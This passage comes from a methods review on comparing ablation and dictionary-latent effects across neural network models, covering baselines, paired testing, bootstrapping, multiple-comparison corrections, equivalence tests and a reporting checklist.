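| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Across three layers in two models, the trained dictionary was significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Korznikov and colleagues summarise the baselines as matching trained dictionaries, with baseline scores of 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.72 on both for trained dictionaries. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines, and neither baseline does best on both tests.

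The baseline that does best on causal editing is also far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction perpendicular to that starting value. Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the 0.6 to about 0.31, but the causal editing score falls only to 0.681. The test therefore seems fairly insensitive to the directions, so a small difference between two dictionaries' scores would mean little.

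Causal editing moves many latents at once, and a training procedure chooses which ones, so these scores don't show what happens when a researcher ablates a single latent. Noël tested that directly, measuring KL divergence per unit of perturbation norm. (On raw KL, one of these comparisons between trained and untrained dictionaries came out the other way, as described earlier.)

| Comparison | Ratio of effects | 95% interval |
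|---|---|---|
| Released dictionary to untrained dictionary | 2.27 | 1.93 to 2.66 |
| Noël's trained dictionary to untrained dictionary | 2.10 | 1.84 to 2.42 |
| Noël's trained dictionary to one kept near random directions | 1.19 | 1.02 to 1.39 |

Single-latent ablation distinguishes trained dictionaries from untrained ones, but trained dictionaries keep most of their advantage even when their directions stay near their random values. Noël attributes most of this advantage to the trained encoder, which determines when each latent is active and how strongly.

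The smaller advantage varies with the dictionaries compared. Among the six dictionaries from the position experiment, the standard one had 1.11 times the effect of the one with the looser limit on its directions and 1.36 times the effect of the one with the stricter limit. The 1.11 ratio could be due to chance. The other trained dictionaries had 1.01 to 2.30 times the effect of the two with limits. The largest ratio came from the dictionary with half as many active latents. Each of its latents contributes more to the reconstruction, so ablating one removes more.

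As a control, Li matched trained dictionaries with dictionaries of fixed random directions. None of the 3,200 matches passed the output test in any setting. This control is weak because a random direction is rarely close to a trained one. In a stricter control, Li shuffled the matches between trained dictionaries, and again no pair passed. The matched pairs that do pass are therefore very unlikely to be coincidences.

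Differences between seeds can also be larger than the effect under study. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) trained 15 dictionaries on one model and used them for steering, with every intervention at the same norm. Thirteen did worse than the difference between two average activations, and the spread between seeds was larger than the effect one would have claimed from a single dictionary. Reconstruction quality didn't predict which dictionaries would do well.

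A comparison between two families of dictionaries needs dictionaries trained with several seeds from each family, all with the same width and sparsity. Released collections seldom allow this because, as Noël points out, they vary width, sparsity and seed together. With only one dictionary from each family, a researcher can report that the two differ but can't attribute the difference to the training method.

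## Testing a difference and reporting it

To claim that an effect differs between two models, a researcher has to test the difference itself, because an effect can be significant in one model and not in the other without good evidence that the two differ. Suppose ablating a head has an effect of 0.20 in model A and 0.12 in model B, each with a standard error of 0.09. The effect in A is 2.2 standard errors from zero, which counts as significant, and the effect in B is only 1.3. The difference is 0.08, with a standard error of √(0.09² + 0.09²), or about 0.13, so the data are compatible with no difference and even with a larger effect in B.

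The mistake is especially easy to make when one group passes a test far more often than another. Kadu and colleagues compared interactions between heads in the name circuit with interactions between control heads. They required each interaction to exceed ten times the numerical noise, which they measured by repeating the runs with a different batch size. All 281 runs on the circuit's heads passed, but only 111 of 268 control runs did. They called the comparison unresolved because most of the control interactions were too small to measure reliably. The control heads were also in much earlier layers, so even a clear difference could have come from depth.

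### Pairing and bootstrapping

If both models run on the same prompts, the researcher can subtract one effect from the other on each prompt and test the average of these differences. Prompts that give a large effect in one model often do so in the other, and the subtraction removes this shared variation. If the two averages have standard errors s_A and s_B and their errors have correlation r, the standard error of the difference is

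√(s_A² + s_B² − 2·r·s_A·s_B)

If both standard errors are 0.04, the standard error of the difference is 0.057 when the two estimates are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 0.018 when r = 0.9. Asiaee (2026) recommends in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* using the same interventions as well as the same inputs. For resample ablation, that means taking the replacement values from the same donor prompts in both models.

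A bootstrap then gives an interval without assuming that the differences follow a bell curve:

1. Calculate the difference between the models on each of the n prompts.
2. Draw n prompts at random, allowing repeats, and average their differences.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia resample the images 2,000 times, keeping each image's results from the intact model, the ablation and the null together. If the final measure is a ratio, the researcher should recalculate the whole ratio in every resample.

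The resampled units should match the claim. If 1,000 prompts come from eight templates, resampling prompts gives an interval that applies only to those eight templates. Results can differ greatly between templates. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task on GPT-2 small and found two groups of templates, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. Kadu and colleagues took three prompts from each of eight new templates in their replication and summarised each template with one number, so they had eight units.

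Even a correct interval can give false confidence if the test text is narrow. Noël withdrew five claims while working on token positions, and reports that every explanation supported by 96 text sequences failed when tested on 384. Each had been statistically significant and had held up on subsets of the data.

### Variation that more prompts can't reduce

Resampling prompts misses any source of variation that all the prompts share, such as the training seed. It can also miss variation from random replacements. If each of n prompts gets its own K random replacements, the variance of the average effect is

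σ²_prompt/n + σ²_draw/(nK)

and adding prompts reduces both terms. If all the prompts share the same K shuffles, as in Kousar and Zia's nulls, it is

σ²_prompt/n + σ²_shuffle/K

and adding prompts reduces only the first. In the first block of Swin-T, the null's damage had a standard deviation of 1.32 points between shuffles. The average of ten shuffles therefore has a standard error of about 0.42 points from the shuffling alone, even with 50,000 images. That is larger than the block's estimated content effect of 0.32. In the smallest MambaVision, allowing for this variation widened the intervals for single blocks by at most 11%.

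Training seeds can matter as much. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares two language models that differ only in their seed. Their losses differed by 0.013 (95% interval 0.005 to 0.021), which is significant by the usual standard. Two fine-tunes could likewise differ in an ablation effect only because of their seeds. Comparing one base model with one fine-tune can support a claim about those two checkpoints, but a claim about the fine-tuning method needs several runs, with the run as the unit of analysis.

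### Comparing circuits that are unstable

Researchers sometimes compare models by which components appear in each one's circuit, but this is less stable than comparing effects. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, so averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the effect. But if researchers select the circuit by applying a cut-off to these averages, a small change in an average can add or remove a connection. Fast gradient-based approximations make the scores even noisier.

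When Méloux and colleagues resampled the prompts and extracted the circuits again, the overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) between two circuits from the same model averaged 0.56. So an overlap of 0.56 between a base model and its fine-tune would be no evidence that fine-tuning changed the circuit. The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated datasets, so the baseline has to use the same kind of resampling as the comparison. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples.

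Some of this instability comes from the scoring method. The standard method averages gradients evenly along a path from the corrupted input to the clean one. Wu and colleagues instead weight each gradient by how far the activation moves on that stretch of the path, and their circuits were at least as stable across fresh samples of 1,000 prompts. But even when two circuits really do contain different components, they may do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeatedly extracted circuits from prompts with equally common tokens and got different circuits that did the same job. Running each circuit on both sets of prompts is therefore a better test than comparing lists of components.

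### Testing many components

If no head's effect differed between two versions of GPT-2 small, testing all 144 heads at the 5% level would produce about seven significant differences. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00035 here. The Holm correction is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/144, the next with 0.05/143, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. In the smallest MambaVision, five of the 12 blocks had content effects whose 95% intervals excluded zero, but only one remained significant after Holm's correction.

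Neither correction makes the estimated size of the largest effect reliable. The largest difference among 144 heads is probably due partly to chance, so the researcher should measure that head again on new prompts.

Checking the results repeatedly causes a similar problem. A researcher who stops as soon as the interval excludes zero will find too many differences. Fixing the number of prompts beforehand avoids this. Asiaee offers intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. For a score between 0 and 1 and 2,000 prompts, a simple 95% interval extends about 0.03 either side of the estimate, and the simplest version that allows constant checking extends about 0.07. A version that adapts to the observed variance extended about 0.005 in tests on the name task. When Asiaee compared two ways of compressing a small image classifier, the difference was 0.033. The margin of error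 was 0.067 with the simplest version, so the interval included zero, and 0.016 with the adaptive version, so the interval excluded it.

### Claiming that there is no difference

A non-significant difference may only mean that the experiment was too small. To claim that two effects are the same, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then tests whether the data rule out a difference at or below the negative margin and whether they rule out one at or above the positive margin. Both tests succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applies this to ten models by averaging each model's paired differences over seeds and treating the ten averages as the sample.

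Together with the usual test, this gives four possible results:

| 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Excludes zero | Extends beyond the margin | The effects differ |
| Excludes zero | Within the margin | The effects differ, but by too little to matter |
| Includes zero | Within the margin | The effects are equivalent within the margin |
| Includes zero | Extends beyond the margin | Unresolved |

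The largest MambaVision model is an example of the second row. Its average content effect was 0.037 points, with a 95% interval of 0.011 to 0.062, and Kousar and Zia used a margin of 0.10.

A small change in the margin can change the result of an equivalence test. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, five of ten pairs of models are equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in loss, and all ten are at 0.03. Kousar and Zia chose their margin after a pilot but before the main runs, and checked it against how much the null's damage varied between shuffles. Kadu and colleagues chose their margins after exploratory work. One margin was more than ten times the typical interaction they had already seen, so passing the test at that margin meant little, and they gave more weight to a margin set relative to the head's own effect. Some researchers instead report the smallest margin at which their data would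 pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound, because it rules out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible.

Showing equivalence usually takes more data than people expect. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes a comparison with two runs per method and an equivalence margin of 0.01. The 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to 0.043. Even if the methods had been identical, the test would have shown equivalence only about 5% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken 12 runs per method, or about 42 if the true difference were the observed 0.0056.

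A claim of no difference should come with the smallest difference that the experiment could reliably detect. This is about 2.8 standard errors for an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their test could reliably detect advantages of 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and used ablations to confirm that six of these models relied on different components for the two rules. Their method detected the difference in those six models, which makes its failure to find one elsewhere more informative.

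### A worked comparison

In this invented example, a researcher ablates the same head in checkpoints A and B and measures the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, in nats. The effect is 0.42 in A (95% interval 0.36 to 0.48) and 0.30 in B (0.25 to 0.35). Dividing half the width of each interval by 1.96 gives standard errors of 0.031 and 0.026. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.12 has a standard error of 0.040 and a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.20.

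The researcher then runs size-matched null ablations, which have effects of 0.25 in A and 0.08 in B. Subtracting these effects leaves content effects of 0.17 in A and 0.22 in B, each with a standard error of 0.04. The difference (A minus B) is now −0.05, with a standard error of 0.057.

| Stage | A | B | A − B (95% interval) | What the researcher can write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw effect | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.20) | "Ablating the head does more damage in A than in B." |
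| Size-matched null | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.25) | "Unrelated pushes of the same size as each ablation also do more damage in A." |
| Content effect | 0.17 | 0.22 | −0.05 (−0.16 to 0.06) | "The ablation does more damage than its null in both checkpoints, but we can't tell which has the larger content effect." |

The row for the nulls matters because a significant raw difference and a non-significant content difference don't show that the correction changed anything. The change from 0.12 to −0.05 is exactly the difference between the nulls, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. This interval assumes that the nulls' errors are independent of the ablations' errors.

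These results support neither "A depends more on the head" nor "A and B depend on it equally". The 90% interval for the difference in content effects is about −0.14 to 0.04, so an equivalence test would pass only with a margin above 0.14, which is most of A's content effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.16 or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take roughly ten times as many prompts, assuming that prompts are the only source of error.

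Pairing the checkpoints by running both on the same prompts might settle the question with less effort. If the errors in their content effects had a correlation of 0.9, the interval would shrink to about −0.085 to −0.015. The researcher could then write that B has the larger content effect, although A has the larger raw effect.

### Averages that hide opposite effects

An average effect can be estimated precisely and still be far from the effect on most prompts. Suppose ablating a head lowers the score by 0.30 on every prompt in model A. In model B, it lowers the score by 1.0 on 65% of prompts and raises it by 1.0 on the other 35%. Both models have an average drop of 0.30, and with enough prompts they would pass an equivalence test.

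*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, an informal note, describes a common problem with averaging effects over prompts. If an intervention has an effect on one set of prompts and none on another, the average over both sets shows an effect, and the researcher may attribute it to the whole task. In one case, a dictionary latent seemed important for the name task, but it was active only in sentences where the repeated name was the first of the two. The latent may still matter for those sentences, but a paper that used mostly such sentences would report a larger effect than one that used few, even for the same latent in the same model.

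In the note's other case, which is about steering, the average result improved smoothly as the dose increased, but a substantial fraction of individual examples moved the wrong way.

With a fixed replacement value, rerunning a prompt gives the same effect, so differences between prompts aren't measurement noise. With resampling, the researcher should first average over several replacements for each prompt. A plot of the paired difference on each prompt will show whether the signs are mixed. It should show raw differences, not ratios, which small denominators can distort.

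The note recommends reporting the variance beside the mean, but warns that testing subgroups until one explains the variance is p-hacking. Researchers can avoid this by specifying the subgroups in advance, such as prompts that share a template or an order of names, or by checking that a subgroup also explains the variance on new prompts.

### A reporting list

The list below combines the choices discussed so far with the protocols in Noël's paper, Kousar and Zia's, and Kadu and colleagues'. If a paper leaves out an item, readers can't check that step, though the researchers may still have done it. Noël audited five papers that ablate single latents and found that only one indicated the token position, but points out that the others may have controlled for it without saying so. Noël's own first draft also left out the position.

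| What to report | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|
| The exact component, and the token positions ablated and measured | A latent has one effect size and no position, or each dictionary uses its own most active token |
| The replacement value, the inputs behind it, and whose mean it is | The paper says only "mean ablation" |
| Intact and ablated scores for both models, on at least two output measures | The paper gives only percentages or normalised scores |
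| The perturbation norm, and a size-matched null with several random draws | The paper equates damage with importance, or uses one random direction of unknown length |
| An off-distribution check in both models | The check covers one model, or the paper assumes that replacement values from real runs are safe |
| Joint ablations wherever single effects are small | The paper calls a component unused because ablating it alone did little |
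| An interval for the difference itself, paired by prompt | "Significant in A but not in B", or separate error bars only |
| The unit of resampling | Thousands of prompts from a handful of templates count as independent |
| Variation over training runs or dictionary seeds | One checkpoint or dictionary per condition supports a claim about a whole method |
| The number of components tested, and fresh prompts for the chosen ones | Only the top few heads appear, with effects from the prompts that selected them |
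| For "no difference", a margin chosen in advance and the smallest detectable difference | "p > 0.05, so the models are the same" |
| The spread of effects over prompts, with subgroups named in advance | Only averages appear, or a subgroup appears for the first time in the results |
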